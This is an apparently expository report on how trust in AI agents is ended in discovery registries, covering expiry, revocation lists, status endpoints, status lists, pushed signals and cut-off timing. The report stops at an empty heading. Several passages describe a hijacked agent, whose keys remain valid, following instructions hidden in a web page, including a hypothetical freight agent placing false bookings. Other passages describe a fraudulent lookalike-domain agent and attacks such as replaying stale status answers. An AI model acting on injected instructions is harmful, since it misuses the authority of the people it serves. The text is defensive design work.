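# Revocation, expiry and delisting of AI agents in discovery registries

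## Agents, registries and the ways trust in an agent can end

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task on someone's behalf. It plans steps, calls tools such as databases or payment services, and uses the results to decide what to do next. When agents from different organisations interact, such as when a purchasing agent asks a supplier's invoicing agent for a price, each side has to find the other and decide whether to trust it. A discovery registry supports both tasks by mapping an agent's name to information on how to reach the agent and why to trust it.

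Trust in an agent has to be removable. Operators (the parties that run agents and hold their private keys) shut agents down. Thieves copy keys, attackers take over agents without stealing their keys, and some agents are frauds from the day they register. Someone then has to tell every relying party, meaning every agent, gateway or service that checks the agent's credentials before dealing with it, because the agent can keep doing harm until they have all acted.

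Registries differ in what they list. Raskar, Chari and colleagues (2025) proposed NANDA in *Beyond DNS* as an index of very short records that point to longer signed descriptions of agents. The Agent Name Service (ANS) ties each agent to an internet domain name after a registration authority has checked who controls the domain. GoDaddy's *ANS Developer Documentation* gives a production address for the service. The Model Context Protocol (2025) project launched the MCP Registry as a preview. It is an open catalogue of MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools and data to AI applications. An MCP server is more a tool than an agent, but removing a bad one poses much the same problem.

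### What a signature shows

All three depend on public-key signatures at some point. An operator generates a pair of linked numbers: a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which it can share with anyone. Software uses the private key to compute a signature over a document, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the document. The check fails if even one character has changed. Without the private key, nobody can in practice produce a signature that passes.

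A credential is a statement signed by an issuer, such as "this public key belongs to the agent at support.example.com until 5 October". A relying party that already trusts the issuer can then accept the agent's key. Because anyone can copy a credential, the relying party also sends fresh data for the agent to sign when they connect. The signature shows that whoever is at the other end holds the private key at that moment.

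A signature shows which key signed, but not who held the key or why the program used it. A certificate will also keep passing the signature check after its issuer no longer wants it trusted. The relying party therefore also needs either an expiry date, which the issuer writes into the credential at the start, or a later revocation notice, which the relying party has to fetch.

### One lookup, from name to connection

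Suppose an agent needs a translation and knows the name of another agent that does translations. In the design of Raskar and colleagues the lookup runs like this:

1. The agent sends the name to the index and gets back an index record. The record holds an identifier, the web addresses of the metadata document, a time to live (TTL) and the index's signature. The TTL is how long a copy may serve before the agent must fetch a new one, and in their sample record it is one hour.
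2. The agent fetches the metadata document, called AgentFacts in NANDA, either from the operator's own domain or from a third-party host that hides who is asking. The document lists the translator's endpoints, skills and certifications.
3. The agent checks the credentials. It verifies the signatures, confirms that it trusts the issuers, looks at the expiry dates and consults the issuers' revocation lists.
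4. The agent picks an endpoint, the two sides authenticate, and work begins.

A client can detect a withdrawn credential only in steps 2 and 3, but the same paper also describes a direct path that skips them and goes straight from the index record to the endpoint. The paper leaves open whether a client must always read the metadata document. After the first handshake, the two agents do not need the index again until their session expires.

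The agent may keep copies of both the index record and the translator's list of endpoints. It may keep the list for one to six hours if the addresses are stable and for five to fifteen minutes if they rotate. Users have even less direct contact with the MCP Registry. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) describes client applications that poll the registry, store the data locally and serve their users without calling it live.

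*OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (Xu, 2026) describes an infrastructure project for agent networks. Before connecting, the relying agent should verify the other agent's identity, the authority that accepted it, its current status, and whether the discovery service had permission to list it. The discovery service itself needs both an active entry in the network's governance records and a valid credential, so the network can cut off a bad registry node as well as a bad agent.

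### Expiry, revocation, suspension and delisting

Trust in an agent can end in four ways, and none of them stops the agent's program.

| | What changes | What keeps working | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The end date in the credential passes | The endpoint, the keys, usually the registry entry | No, though the operator can obtain a new credential |
| Revocation | The issuer withdraws the credential before its end date | The endpoint, the keys, and acceptance by anyone who does not check status | No |
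| Suspension | The issuer withdraws the credential for the time being | The same as under revocation | Yes |
| Delisting | The registry drops the agent from its answers | The credentials, the endpoint, and every copy of the address already in circulation | Depends on the registry |

Expiry needs no message, because the relying party can check the expiry date against its own clock. Revocation and suspension do need one, typically a status list, which is a signed file that marks which credentials the issuer has withdrawn. Longley, Sporny and Steele (2025), in *Bitstring Status List v1.0*, the World Wide Web Consortium's standard for such files, define revocation as irreversible and suspension as reversible. They also point out that a change in a credential's status may not affect what the credential attests to. If someone compromises the mechanism that signed a digital diploma, the issuer can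 revoke the diploma, but the graduate still has the degree. Similarly, an agent with a revoked certificate keeps its tools, memory and network connection, and loses only the acceptance of parties that check the certificate's status. The standard also allows a party other than the issuer to control a credential's status, and so to revoke it.

Delisting is easy to confuse with revocation, partly because some designs combine them. The original ANS paper, *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025), puts removing a registry entry and invalidating the agent's certificate under one heading. The successor draft, *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), separates them. When the registration authority confirms that something is wrong, it publishes a "suppression" event, and discovery services that follow its feed drop the agent from their indexes. The authority can reverse this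 delisting, but "revocation is permanent."

A delisted agent can still answer anyone who has its address, whether from an earlier lookup or a configuration file. Delisting has even less effect when the delisted agent is the one making the call. In the ANS draft, the receiving side checks the caller's certificate against the certificate authority without looking the caller up in a directory, so the call goes through if the certificate is valid. The A2A protocol, a standard for messages between agents, also allows discovery without a registry. A client can fetch an agent's metadata document, called an Agent Card, from a fixed address on the agent's own domain, in which case there is no registry entry to remove.

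A platform that hosts agents as well as listing them can stop an agent's traffic as well as remove its listing. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026), on Amazon's AgentCore platform, defines a "retired" agent as one that has left discovery and no longer serves traffic. Under the MCP Registry's *moderation policy*, by contrast, maintainers mark a removed server as deleted but normally leave its metadata readable, and downstream catalogues decide whether to drop it.

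### Four cases

An operator may retire an agent without anyone having acted dishonestly. In an example from Courtney and colleagues' draft, an operator requests revocation with the reason "cessation of operation". The registration authority marks the agent revoked and returns a list of four DNS (domain name system) records that the operator still has to delete. Retirement is seldom urgent, but the operator may forget a credential that remains valid for months, or a domain name that lapses and is then registered by a stranger. The draft addresses the second risk by requiring revocation when control of the domain changes. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, recommend keeping "retired" as a separate state, so that ending an agent's authority does not erase records an auditor would later need.

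A thief who copies an agent's private key can produce signatures that relying parties cannot distinguish from the agent's own. Revocation works well in this case because it invalidates that key's credential for both the thief and the agent, and the operator can then register again with a new key. Delisting would be nearly useless because it would hide the real agent's address and leave the thief with a working key.

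An agent can be hijacked while its keys remain valid. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the agent reads during its work, and the language model follows them as though they were part of the task. Surapani and colleagues describe the attack as a way around authorization, in which the agent acts on untrusted text with the authority of the human who set the task. The resulting request comes from the right agent with the right credential, but the human never approved it.

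Older revocation practice has no obvious category for an agent whose keys are safe but whose instructions come from an attacker. The CA/Browser Forum, which sets rules for web certificates, lists five reasons that a certificate authority must record when they apply: key compromise, privilege withdrawn, cessation of operation, affiliation changed and superseded. "Privilege withdrawn" is perhaps the closest, but none of the five describes this case. Surapani and colleagues propose broader triggers for agents, including detected injections, poisoned memory and abnormal patterns of calls. Suspension often suits a hijacked agent better than revocation, because the operator may be able to clean it up and return it to service.

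**The agent malicious from the start.** In this case, the operator is the attacker. Courtney and colleagues imagine an attacker who registers a domain that resembles a supplier's, obtains a valid certificate for it and waits for payment agents to arrive. The certificate is accurate because the attacker does control that domain. No theft or takeover marks the start of the problem, and the operator, the only party able to shut the agent down, will not do so, which leaves outsiders to detect it. The Model Context Protocol project relies on community members to flag servers that carry malicious code or impersonate real services, and its maintainers then remove the entries.

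### The five steps of cut-off time

Cut-off time runs from the start of an agent's misuse until the last relying party refuses the agent. It divides into five steps.

Detection lasts until someone who could act learns of the misuse. Decision covers confirming the evidence and getting authority to cut the agent off. The ANS draft makes this step slower on purpose: the registration authority must not act on a report from a single monitor and must verify each finding for itself, so that a false report cannot take down an honest agent. Publication is the time the issuer or registry needs to put the withdrawal where others can see it. Pickup is the time a relying party takes to learn of it, and enforcement the time it then takes to turn the agent away. With $i$ running over the relying parties, the total is

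$$T = t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{publish}} + \max_i \left( t_{\text{pickup},i} + t_{\text{enforce},i} \right).$$

The maximum is there because the slowest relying party sets the figure.

A delay before third parties learn of a revocation has legal as well as technical consequences. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that revocation ends an agent's actual authority, but that at common law the principal (the person or company the agent acts for) stays bound to a third party who deals with the agent in good faith and without notice of the revocation. A company that has revoked its agent may therefore still owe money on deals the agent makes before the other party learns of the revocation.

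Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, show that a revocation can be received without taking effect. They split the path after the decision into six stages: the issuer records the revocation, a transmitter queues it, a receiver acknowledges it, the receiver stores it, the gateways install it, and the harmful effects stop. In their experiments, a receiver could acknowledge and store a revocation while the gateways behind it, which had not received it, kept admitting the agent's calls, and no record from the first four stages could have revealed this.

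In a hypothetical example, a freight-booking agent reads a web page with hidden instructions at midnight and starts placing one false booking every five minutes.

| Step | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A customer complains to the operator at nine in the morning | 9 h |
| Decision | An engineer confirms the fraud and gets approval to suspend the agent's credential | 45 min |
| Publication | The issuer signs and posts a new status list | 5 min |
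| Pickup | The slowest carrier's old copy of the list runs out and it fetches the new one | 60 min |
| Enforcement | That carrier's gateway closes a session it already had open | 10 min |

The total is 11 hours, enough for 132 false bookings. If the issuer updated the status list and the carriers picked up the change with no delay, the cut-off time would fall to 9 hours 55 minutes and the agent would place 119 bookings, about a tenth fewer. Halving the detection time while keeping the slow list would cut the agent off after six and a half hours and 78 bookings. Adding credentials that last only minutes to the fast list would not help, because the issuer keeps renewing them until it learns of a problem.

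These proportions are plausible. Courtney and colleagues allow up to 24 hours for a monitor to notice a changed DNS record, five minutes for a revocation to reach the certificate authority's lists, and a median of half a second to seal an event in the transparency log, a public record from which nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. Their sample DNS records can stay cached for an hour. These figures are design targets rather than measurements. The 24-hour target would not apply to the freight agent, because the monitor compares published records and files with the log, and a hijack through a web page need not change any of them.

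A fast list is worth having when detection is quick. Suppose someone steals the freight agent's key, an automatic scanner detects the misuse within two minutes, and a standing rule triggers revocation one minute later. With the slow list and the same gateway, cut-off takes 78 minutes, including 65 for publication and pickup. With the perfect list, it takes 13 minutes.

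## How expiry, revocation lists and status checks work

An issuer's decision can reach relying parties by about half a dozen routes, and how long publication and pickup take depends on the route. Engineers built most of these routes for web certificates, company logins and digital identity cards, before AI agents needed them. All of them compensate for the fact that a signature still verifies after the issuer withdraws what it signed.

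Withdrawing a credential changes none of its bytes, so it still passes signature and expiry checks. A relying party that has only the credential therefore cannot tell whether the issuer has withdrawn it.

In *SoK*, a survey of identity systems in which people hold their own credentials, Krul and Ruj (2024) explain that designers let a service judge a credential without contacting its issuer because this keeps the issuer from being involved in every transaction. The drawback is that the service has to learn about any later changes separately. In *Provable Authority*, a design paper from the identity company ChainIT, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe how a payment agent can therefore produce a valid signature after the authority of the person or organisation behind it has changed.

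### Short-lived credentials

An issuer can avoid sending revocation notices by making credentials so short-lived that waiting for them to expire is acceptable. Suppose it signs credentials that last ten minutes, and the agent's software requests a new one before each expires. The relying party can check whether a credential has expired by comparing its end time with the clock, without fetching anything. To cut the agent off, the issuer stops renewing, and the last credential expires within ten minutes. The issuer can resume renewing later, so this also works as a suspension.

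An outage at the issuer has the same effect as a decision to cut everyone off. All its agents stop within ten minutes, including the honest ones, and the relying parties can do little about it. The lifetime therefore has to be longer than the outages the issuer expects.

A client checking expiry also has to allow for clock errors. Ito, Wilson and colleagues discuss this problem for status messages in *The Lightweight Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) Profile for High-Volume Environments*. Well-connected computers usually agree on the time to a fraction of a second, but elsewhere a client may have to tolerate a difference as large as a day. With that tolerance, a ten-minute credential would in effect last a day.

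In *Token Status List (TSL)*, Looker, Bastian and Bormann (2026) name the extra burden on the issuer's infrastructure as the drawback of short credential lifetimes. For 100,000 agents with ten-minute credentials, the issuer would sign 14.4 million credentials a day, or about 170 a second. An ordinary server can sign at that rate, so keeping the signing service up almost all the time is probably harder.

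### Certificate revocation lists

A certificate revocation list (CRL) lets the issuer withdraw a certificate before it expires. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008) sets out the internet standard for these lists. According to Docs.rs, a documentation site for the Rust programming language, a CRL contains the issuer's name, the time of this update, optionally the time of the next one, and the serial number and revocation date of each withdrawn certificate.

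The issuer signs the revocation list and posts it at an address that it writes into its certificates. The relying party downloads the list, checks the signature and searches for the serial number of the certificate it is checking. If the number is absent, the issuer had not revoked the certificate when it signed the list. The relying party normally keeps the list until the next update is due. If the download then fails, the relying party has to choose between trusting an old list and turning the agent away.

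The file grows with every revocation, which is the main weakness of the format. Each entry contains a full serial number, and a relying party must download every entry to check one agent.

### Status endpoints

With a status endpoint, the relying party asks about one certificate only. The usual protocol is the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). Santesson, Myers and colleagues (2013), in *X.509 Internet Public Key Infrastructure Online Certificate Status Protocol*, give large stock trades and high-value fund transfers as cases that need it. The relying party sends the certificate's serial number and a fingerprint of its issuer to a server called a responder. The responder returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The signing key belongs to the issuer, to a responder the issuer has certified for this job, or to another responder the relying party already trusts.

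A "good" response means only that no certificate with that serial number is both within its validity dates and revoked. Santesson and colleagues point out that the issuer may never have issued a certificate with that number. The standard allows, but does not require, a responder to answer "revoked" for numbers that were never issued.

Signing a new answer for every query takes a lot of computation when millions of clients ask. Ito and colleagues therefore describe a lighter version in which the responder signs answers in advance and clients and network caches store them. In their example, an answer is valid from 1 a.m. on 19 March 2023 until 1 a.m. on 21 March. If the issuer had revoked the certificate five minutes into that period, a client with the stored answer could have kept accepting the certificate for almost two days. An endpoint that serves stored answers can therefore be as slow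 to inform clients of a revocation as a revocation list.

Stored answers also weaken a defence against replay, in which an attacker records a "good" answer before the revocation and presents it afterwards. The client can put a random number in its query and check that the signed answer contains the same number, which shows that the answer is new. A responder that signs its answers in advance cannot include that number. Ito and colleagues tell clients not to reject an answer merely because the number is missing, but to rely on the answer's dates instead, so the recorded answer works until it expires.

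A client that checked the status of the responder's own certificate would need another responder, whose certificate would also need checking, and so on. The same profile recommends a marker in that certificate that tells clients to skip the check, and compensates with a short certificate lifetime. One of the main systems for explicit revocation therefore relies on expiry for its responders' own certificates.

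### Stapled status

With stapling, the agent, rather than the relying party, fetches the signed status response for the agent's certificate and sends it with the certificate. The relying party does not have to trust the agent to report the status accurately, because the agent cannot alter what the responder signed. One fetch can serve thousands of relying parties, and none of them has to contact the issuer.

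Stapling is weak because the party under suspicion chooses which answer to present. A thief with a stolen key can show the last "good" answer until it expires, then leave it out. Stapling therefore protects only relying parties that refuse an agent without a staple or look up the status themselves. Looker and colleagues also note that stapling solves some of OCSP's problems but makes the data less current.

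### One bit per credential

A status list reduces each credential's entry to one or a few bits at a fixed position. Longley and colleagues give the example of an employee's identity credential, and an agent's credential would work the same way. The employee's credential contains two entries. One has the purpose "revocation" and gives the address of list 3 and the index 94567. The other has the purpose "suspension" and gives the address of list 4 and the index 23452. Software that checked only the revocation entry would accept a suspended employee's credential.

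The revocation check runs as follows:

1. The relying party downloads list 3, verifies its signature and confirms that its purpose is revocation.
2. It decompresses the list and checks that there are at least 131,072 entries, the default minimum. At one bit each, they take up 131,072 ÷ 8 = 16,384 bytes, or 16 kilobytes.
3. It goes to bit 94567, counting from zero at the left. Since 94567 = 8 × 11820 + 7, this is the last bit of byte 11820.
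4. If the bit is 0, the credential is not revoked. If it is 1, it is.

Long runs of zeros compress well. In the standard's illustration, a full list with two revoked credentials shrinks to 135 bytes.

Looker and colleagues compare bit lists with compressed arrays of 128-bit identifiers, which stand in for a certificate revocation list (CRL). For a million credentials with 1% revoked, the bit list takes 13.7 kilobytes and the identifier array takes 157.7 kilobytes. With half revoked, the bit list takes 122 kilobytes and the array takes 7.6 megabytes. These sizes exclude signatures and other overhead.

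The list's TTL sets most of the delay before a relying party sees a revocation. The W3C standard expresses the TTL in milliseconds, so an issuer that wants one hour writes 3,600,000. Suppose a relying party downloads a list with that TTL at 10:00, and at 10:01 the issuer publishes a new one with bit 94567 set to revoke a credential. The relying party fetches a new copy at 11:00, so it accepts the revoked credential for 59 minutes.

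The delay can exceed the TTL. If the issuer publishes every 15 minutes, a revocation may have to wait that long to get into a list. A content delivery network, a set of servers that keep copies close to users, may then hand out a copy that is already almost an hour old, and the relying party may start its own hour at the download. The worst case is

$$15 + 60 + 60 = 135 \text{ minutes}.$$

Looker and colleagues describe both ways of counting and recommend counting from the download because it spreads the load on the server. Counting from the time of signing gives critical applications fresher data, which in this example would be up to an hour more recent.

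The TTL marks when a relying party should try to get a new copy of the list. A separate end date marks when it must stop using the old one, which limits how long an attacker can keep it on the old copy by blocking the download. The sample list in the draft by Looker and colleagues has a TTL of 12 hours and an end date 7,000 days after signing, or about 19 years. The dates are surely placeholders, but a developer who copied them would leave each relying party to reject very old lists under its own policy.

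That draft is the Internet Engineering Task Force's counterpart to the W3C standard for other credential formats, including the JSON web tokens common in online logins. In early November 2026 it was in the publication queue for a first edit and close to becoming a standard. The draft separates issuing the credential, signing the status list and hosting it, though one organisation may combine these jobs. Any company can host the list without being able to change it. The draft also allows two, four or eight bits per credential, so that "valid", "invalid" and "suspended" fit into one list. An issuer can publish a directory of all its lists, so a relying party can download them in advance and work offline for a while.

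The two formats are similar enough that a program could misread one as the other. The W3C standard numbers the bits in each byte from the left, and the IETF draft numbers them from the right. A program that read the W3C list in IETF order would read the wrong end of byte 11820 and report the status of credential 94560 instead of 94567. The formats also differ in their TTL units, which are milliseconds in the W3C standard and seconds in the IETF draft. A program that read the W3C value of 3,600,000 as seconds would keep the list for almost 42 days instead of one hour.

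An unset bit has the same limit as OCSP's "good". Looker and colleagues recommend that issuers set unused positions to "valid", which hides how many credentials exist. As a result, the bit cannot confirm that the issuer ever assigned that position to a credential.

### What a status check reveals

A query to a status endpoint names one certificate, so the responder, and therefore often the issuer, can learn which agent is dealing with which relying party and when. Longley and colleagues give the example of a bar that checks a driving licence, where the issuing authority would find out that the driver went drinking. Status checks on agents expose commercial activity. For example, an issuer that sees a steel supplier check a carmaker's purchasing agent every few minutes can infer that the two are negotiating.

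A relying party sends the same request to download a shared list whichever credential it wants to check. The issuer may learn the relying party's network address, but not which of the list's 131,072 positions it reads. Once the relying party has a stored copy, it can check further agents without making any request.

How well downloading a whole status list hides which agent is being checked depends on the number of credentials actually issued. If an issuer has certified only 40 agents, a download narrows the choice to 40, however long the list is. A dishonest issuer can defeat this protection by giving every credential its own list, so each download reveals which agent is being checked. Looker and colleagues observe that a relying party that handles many credentials could notice this by comparing the number of lists with the number of credentials. Hosting the lists with a third party, or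 downloading them through a relay that hides the requester's address, helps against an issuer that records who downloads them.

Shared lists also reveal information to anyone who has seen an agent's index number. They can keep checking its bit, so a competitor could learn the day an agent was suspended. Issuers can limit this by reissuing the credential with a new index, every three months in an example from Longley and colleagues. Publishing the reason for a withdrawal reveals more than the bit alone. Unlike a person, an agent with a public name loses little privacy when its credential carries one more identifying number.

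Some of the privacy advice works against quick revocation. Longley and colleagues encourage relying parties to store lists, and they advise issuers to change entries as rarely as possible, ideally never, because observers can learn something from each change. Suspending agents at the first sign of a hijack would mean changing entries more often.

### Pushed signals

In the methods described so far, the relying party or the agent has to fetch status information. In the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, a service that learns of security events, called a transmitter, instead sends them to receivers that have subscribed to a stream. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines the events, such as "session revoked" or "credential change".

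The transmitter signs a short message for each event and either posts it to the receiver's address or holds it until the receiver polls for it. The receiver verifies the signature, acknowledges the message and decides what action to take. If no acknowledgement arrives, the transmitter can try again. When everything works, the receiver learns of the event within seconds, without waiting for a TTL to run out.

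A receiver, however, can't tell a broken stream from one that has no signals to send. The framework lets a receiver request a test message to check that the stream works, and a careful receiver would do so regularly and treat a missing reply as a failed check. Liu and colleagues showed that a receiver can acknowledge a revocation before its gateways have applied it, so an acknowledgement doesn't prove that the revocation has taken effect. Signals also reduce privacy, because the transmitter has to know who its receivers are and often which users or agents each of them wants to hear about.

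*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a request that a security tool or an outside identity provider can send to an authorization server, which issues the tokens that open other services. The request is to revoke all of a user's tokens and require a new login before issuing more. This is more forceful than a CAEP event, which reports what happened and leaves the response to the receiver. It would suit a company that wants to stop every agent acting for a compromised employee. Services that check only a token's signature and expiry date would still accept the old tokens until they expired.

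### Why a signed revocation cannot show that everyone saw it

An issuer could also send out a signed revocation notice, separate from any list or stream. *Portable Revocation Statements for Action-Bound Authorization Artifacts* (Schrock, 2026) specifies such a notice for the approvals under which agents act, such as permission to make one particular payment. The notice identifies the approval and includes a fingerprint of the approved action, a date and a signature. A relying party can check it without a network connection.

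The relying party runs nine checks and ignores the notice if any of them fails. The most important check is that the relying party already knows the signing key from another source. Otherwise, anyone could generate a key and "revoke" a competitor's agent. The fingerprint stops an attacker from presenting the revocation of one action as the revocation of another.

A notice that passes verification proves that a known party revoked this approval. It doesn't prove that anyone else received the notice, because the signature depends only on the key and the text, not on how many gateways the notice reached. A relying party with no notice on file also can't conclude that the approval is sound, because someone may have withheld the notice. Schrock therefore reads an empty search as "no valid notice in this collection" and never as "not revoked".

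One valid notice is enough to prove a permanent revocation, and that proof never expires. To show that an approval was still in force at a given time, the relying party needs a signed and dated statement of its status, such as a status list or an OCSP response, and has to decide how old a statement it will accept.

Even when a revocation notice is sent promptly, the action it is meant to stop may start first. Schrock requires systems that follow the strictest version of the design to settle the revocation and the start of the action in one indivisible step. If the action is a payment and the revocation comes first, the system refuses the payment. If the payment comes first, the system records the revocation as late and still treats the payment as made.

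### When the check fails

A relying party will eventually get no usable answer. It can then accept the agent (fail open) or refuse it (fail closed).

The standards tend to favour refusing a certificate or credential when its status can't be confirmed. In the protocol of Santesson and colleagues, the client waits for the responder's reply before accepting the certificate. Ito and colleagues require the client to reject an out-of-date response, though it may try a CRL if the responder doesn't reply. Looker and colleagues recommend rejecting a credential when any step of the status check fails. Longley and colleagues define an error for a failed download but do not prescribe what the relying party does next. Practice has often been more lenient. For example, many web browsers accepted certificates when they received no OCSP response.

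The security argument for failing closed is that an attacker can cause the status check to fail. Anyone who controls part of the network can drop the traffic, or send a false "try later" message, since OCSP responders do not sign their error messages. If the relying party fails open, it will then accept a revoked agent without the attacker having to forge a signature.

The argument for failing open is that if relying parties refuse agents whose status they can't check, an attacker who knocks out the status server can stop every agent that depends on it. Ordinary outages also add up across issuers. Suppose an agent presents credentials from five issuers and each issuer's status service is unreachable 0.1% of the time, independently of the others. A relying party that fails closed and stores no earlier status responses would turn the agent away about 0.5% of the time, or 44 hours a year.

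Storing revocation lists makes the choice between failing open and failing closed easier. If a list has a TTL of one hour and an end date 24 hours after signing, a relying party can keep using its last copy through most outages and still fail closed when that copy reaches its end date. An attacker who blocks updates can then hide a revocation for at most a day. The issuer sets this trade-off when it picks the end date, although a relying party can always apply a stricter limit.

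Blackburn and colleagues sort transactions into three risk tiers by factors such as value, reversibility and the payee's history. The tier determines whether the system can rely on a stored status or must make a live check. "Stale/Unknown" is a separate outcome, so missing information is not treated as a yes or a no. This seems the right approach for agents, whose requests range from reading a public price list to sending money that nobody can get back, but it requires someone to assign the tiers well.

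### The mechanisms compared

The delays below run from the issuer's decision until a relying party that performs the check can know of it.

| Mechanism | Worst-case delay | Load on the issuer | Privacy | If the issuer is offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived credential | One credential lifetime | One signature per agent per lifetime | Issuer sees renewals, not relying parties | Agents stop as their credentials end |
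| Revocation list (CRL) | Publication interval plus storage time | One signature per list, but large downloads | Issuer sees who downloads, not which agent they check | Stored copies work until the next update is due |
| Status endpoint, live answers | Seconds | One signature per query | Issuer can see the agent, the relying party and the time | No answer, so the relying party fails open or closed at once |
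| Status endpoint, answers signed in advance | Validity of the answer, two days in the example above | One signature per certificate per period | As for live answers, except where a cache replies | Stored answers work until they end |
| Stapled status | Validity of the stapled answer | One fetch per agent per period | Issuer does not see relying parties | The staple works until it ends |
| Bitstring or Token Status List | Publication interval plus storage time, or the list's end date if an attacker blocks updates | One signature per list, with small downloads | As for a CRL, if the list covers many agents | Stored copies work until the list ends |
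| Pushed signal | Seconds if it arrives, no limit if it is lost | One message per event and receiver | Transmitter knows the receivers and often their interests | No signals, which looks like a quiet day |

### Expiry alone or explicit revocation

Some designers would drop status checks and rely on short credential lifetimes. The relying party then has no status information to fetch, so an attacker can't block it, nobody has to choose between failing open and failing closed, and no server collects a record of who is dealing with whom. Enforcement is also more dependable, since software that never checks a status list will usually still check an expiry date. A one-hour credential also cuts an agent off sooner than the status list in the example above, which could take 135 minutes.

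One objection is that this scheme only shifts the dependence on the issuer to renewal. Every agent needs a working issuer every hour, so an outage stops them all. Relying parties also cannot tell whether the issuer cut an agent off for fraud or the operator let its renewal script break, and other issuers that have certified the same agent get no warning when one refuses to renew.

Explicit revocation leaves a statement that the credential was revoked, and it can take effect long before the end date. This matters for credentials meant to last, such as the result of a safety audit. An agent with such a credential can keep working while the issuer's signing service is down. Both status-list formats let a server supply the list as it stood at an earlier time, which could help settle whether an agent's credential was in force when the agent agreed to a contract. Looker and colleagues advise against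 offering this without a strong reason, because it also lets outsiders trace an agent's history.

Revocation protects only the relying parties that check a credential's status, and it fully protects only those that also refuse the credential when the check cannot be completed. A five-year credential with a status list that half the relying parties ignore is worse than a one-day credential with no list. A list also speeds up cut-off only if its total delay is shorter than the time the credential has left to run. A list with a 135-minute delay would be useless for an agent's one-hour connection certificate but essential for its one-year audit certificate.

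## What the published agent registry designs specify

NANDA and ANS both combine expiry with explicit revocation. NANDA leaves revocation to the many issuers that certify an agent, and its index mostly just points to the agent's metadata. ANS instead gives each agent one registration authority, which checks the agent's domain, arranges its certificates and records each change of status in a public log.

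### NANDA's index and metadata

Raskar and colleagues designed the index to change as rarely as possible, with a target of about one ten-thousandth as many writes as the domain name system handles. They also aim for 120 bytes per record, which looks optimistic because the web addresses in their sample record total 158 characters. The record has no field for the agent's status. Removing or changing a record could signal a revocation, but the paper gives no procedure for this, and frequent edits would defeat the purpose of a static index.

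Anything that changes goes into AgentFacts, a document of one to three kilobytes that the operator can update without changing the index. Its certifications come from companies, industry consortia and certification authorities, and each group of issuers sets its own revocation rules. An agent with certifications from three issuers can lose one and keep two, and relying parties decide whether the remaining two are enough. A client might, for example, require two independent audits.

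Operators can host AgentFacts almost anywhere, and Raskar and colleagues list "replay window risk" as a drawback. Someone can keep serving an old copy that shows a certification the agent has since lost, and the copy's signature will still verify. Clients can detect this only from the dates in the copy or through a separate status check.

Each layer has its own TTL, and routing tokens last only 30 to 60 seconds. A client can take as long to notice a revocation as the longest TTL it relies on, so a 30-second token doesn't help a client using an endpoint list that it may cache for six hours. The paper also advises clients to cache for less time than the "weakest" credential lasts. Taken literally, this rules out caching the endpoint list for six hours or the index record for one hour whenever an agent holds a five-minute credential.

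### Whether five-minute credentials give sub-second revocation

Sub-second revocation is one of the five guarantees in the NANDA paper's abstract. In the introduction, Raskar and colleagues attribute it to credentials that last less than five minutes. Later, when they compare AgentFacts with A2A's Agent Card, they attribute it to status lists and call it "millisecond revocation". Expiry and status lists work very differently, so the claim is worth testing on each.

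Take expiry alone. Suppose a credential lasts 300 seconds, the agent renews it at the last moment, and the issuer decides at a random time to stop renewing. The time left on the credential, $R$, is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300 seconds. The average is 150 seconds, and the chance that the credential runs out within a second of the decision is

$$P(R \le 1\ \text{s}) = \frac{1}{300} \approx 0.3\%.$$

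An agent that renews each five-minute credential halfway through its life always has at least 150 seconds left, so expiry never cuts it off within a second. Expiry only guarantees a cutoff within five minutes. Guaranteeing one within a second would require credentials that last no more than a second.

A live status check can make a revocation take effect in under a second if the relying party asks the issuer during the interaction and the issuer answers from its current records. Raskar and colleagues want clients to query revocation lists while they interact with an agent. For revocation to be that fast, the client must fetch the current list every time instead of relying on a stored copy. Five-minute credentials are still useful alongside such a check, because if an attacker blocks it and the client fails open, the attacker gains at most five minutes.

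Some clients will never make the check. Besides the direct path from the index record to the endpoint, the paper describes a path through an adaptive resolver, a service that picks the best endpoint for each caller and returns a temporary address or token. A client on this path does not need AgentFacts unless its own policy requires it. Whoever runs the resolver could cut off an agent quickly by no longer issuing tokens, and new connections should then stop within about a minute. In the paper's example, however, the resolver belongs to the company that provides the agent, so this would help if the agent were hijacked but not if the company itself were fraudulent. The paper also sets no maximum session length, and a session continues without the index once it has started.

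The sample AgentFacts document does not fit the claim well either. Its certification runs for a year, from 15 March 2025 to 15 March 2026, and the sample includes no address for a status list, although the credential format could carry one. If the issuer withdrew the certification a day after issuing it, a client that checked only the dates would accept it for another 364 days. In the sample, Salesforce both issues the certification and provides the agent.

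| What the client does | How long it can go on accepting a revoked agent |
|---|---|
| Gets live status from the issuer at every interaction | Under a second, if the issuer publishes at once |
| Relies on a five-minute credential running out | 5 minutes |
| Keeps a status list for an hour | 1 hour |
| Connects from a stored index record without reading AgentFacts | At least the record's TTL, an hour in the sample, and longer if the index leaves the record unchanged |
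| Relies on the end date of the sample certification | Up to a year |
| Continues a session it already had open | Until the session ends |

The sub-second figure is a design goal for the best of these cases, and Raskar and colleagues report no measurements of revocation. They leave formal revocation protocols to future work and list who should set TTLs as an open question.

Scale is another difficulty, since the paper is about an internet of up to trillions of agents. A trillion agents that each renew one credential every 300 seconds need

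$$\frac{10^{12}}{300} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{9} \text{ signatures per second.}$$

If every renewal meant re-signing the whole AgentFacts document, issuers would together produce 3.3 to 10 terabytes of new documents a second. At 10,000 credentials a second per machine, the signing would take about 333,000 machines, not counting spares. Many issuers would share this work. An issuer with a million agents would sign about 3,300 credentials a second, which a few servers could handle. Achieving sub-second revocation by expiry alone would multiply the data volume, signing rates and number of machines by at least 300.

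### The life of an ANS registration

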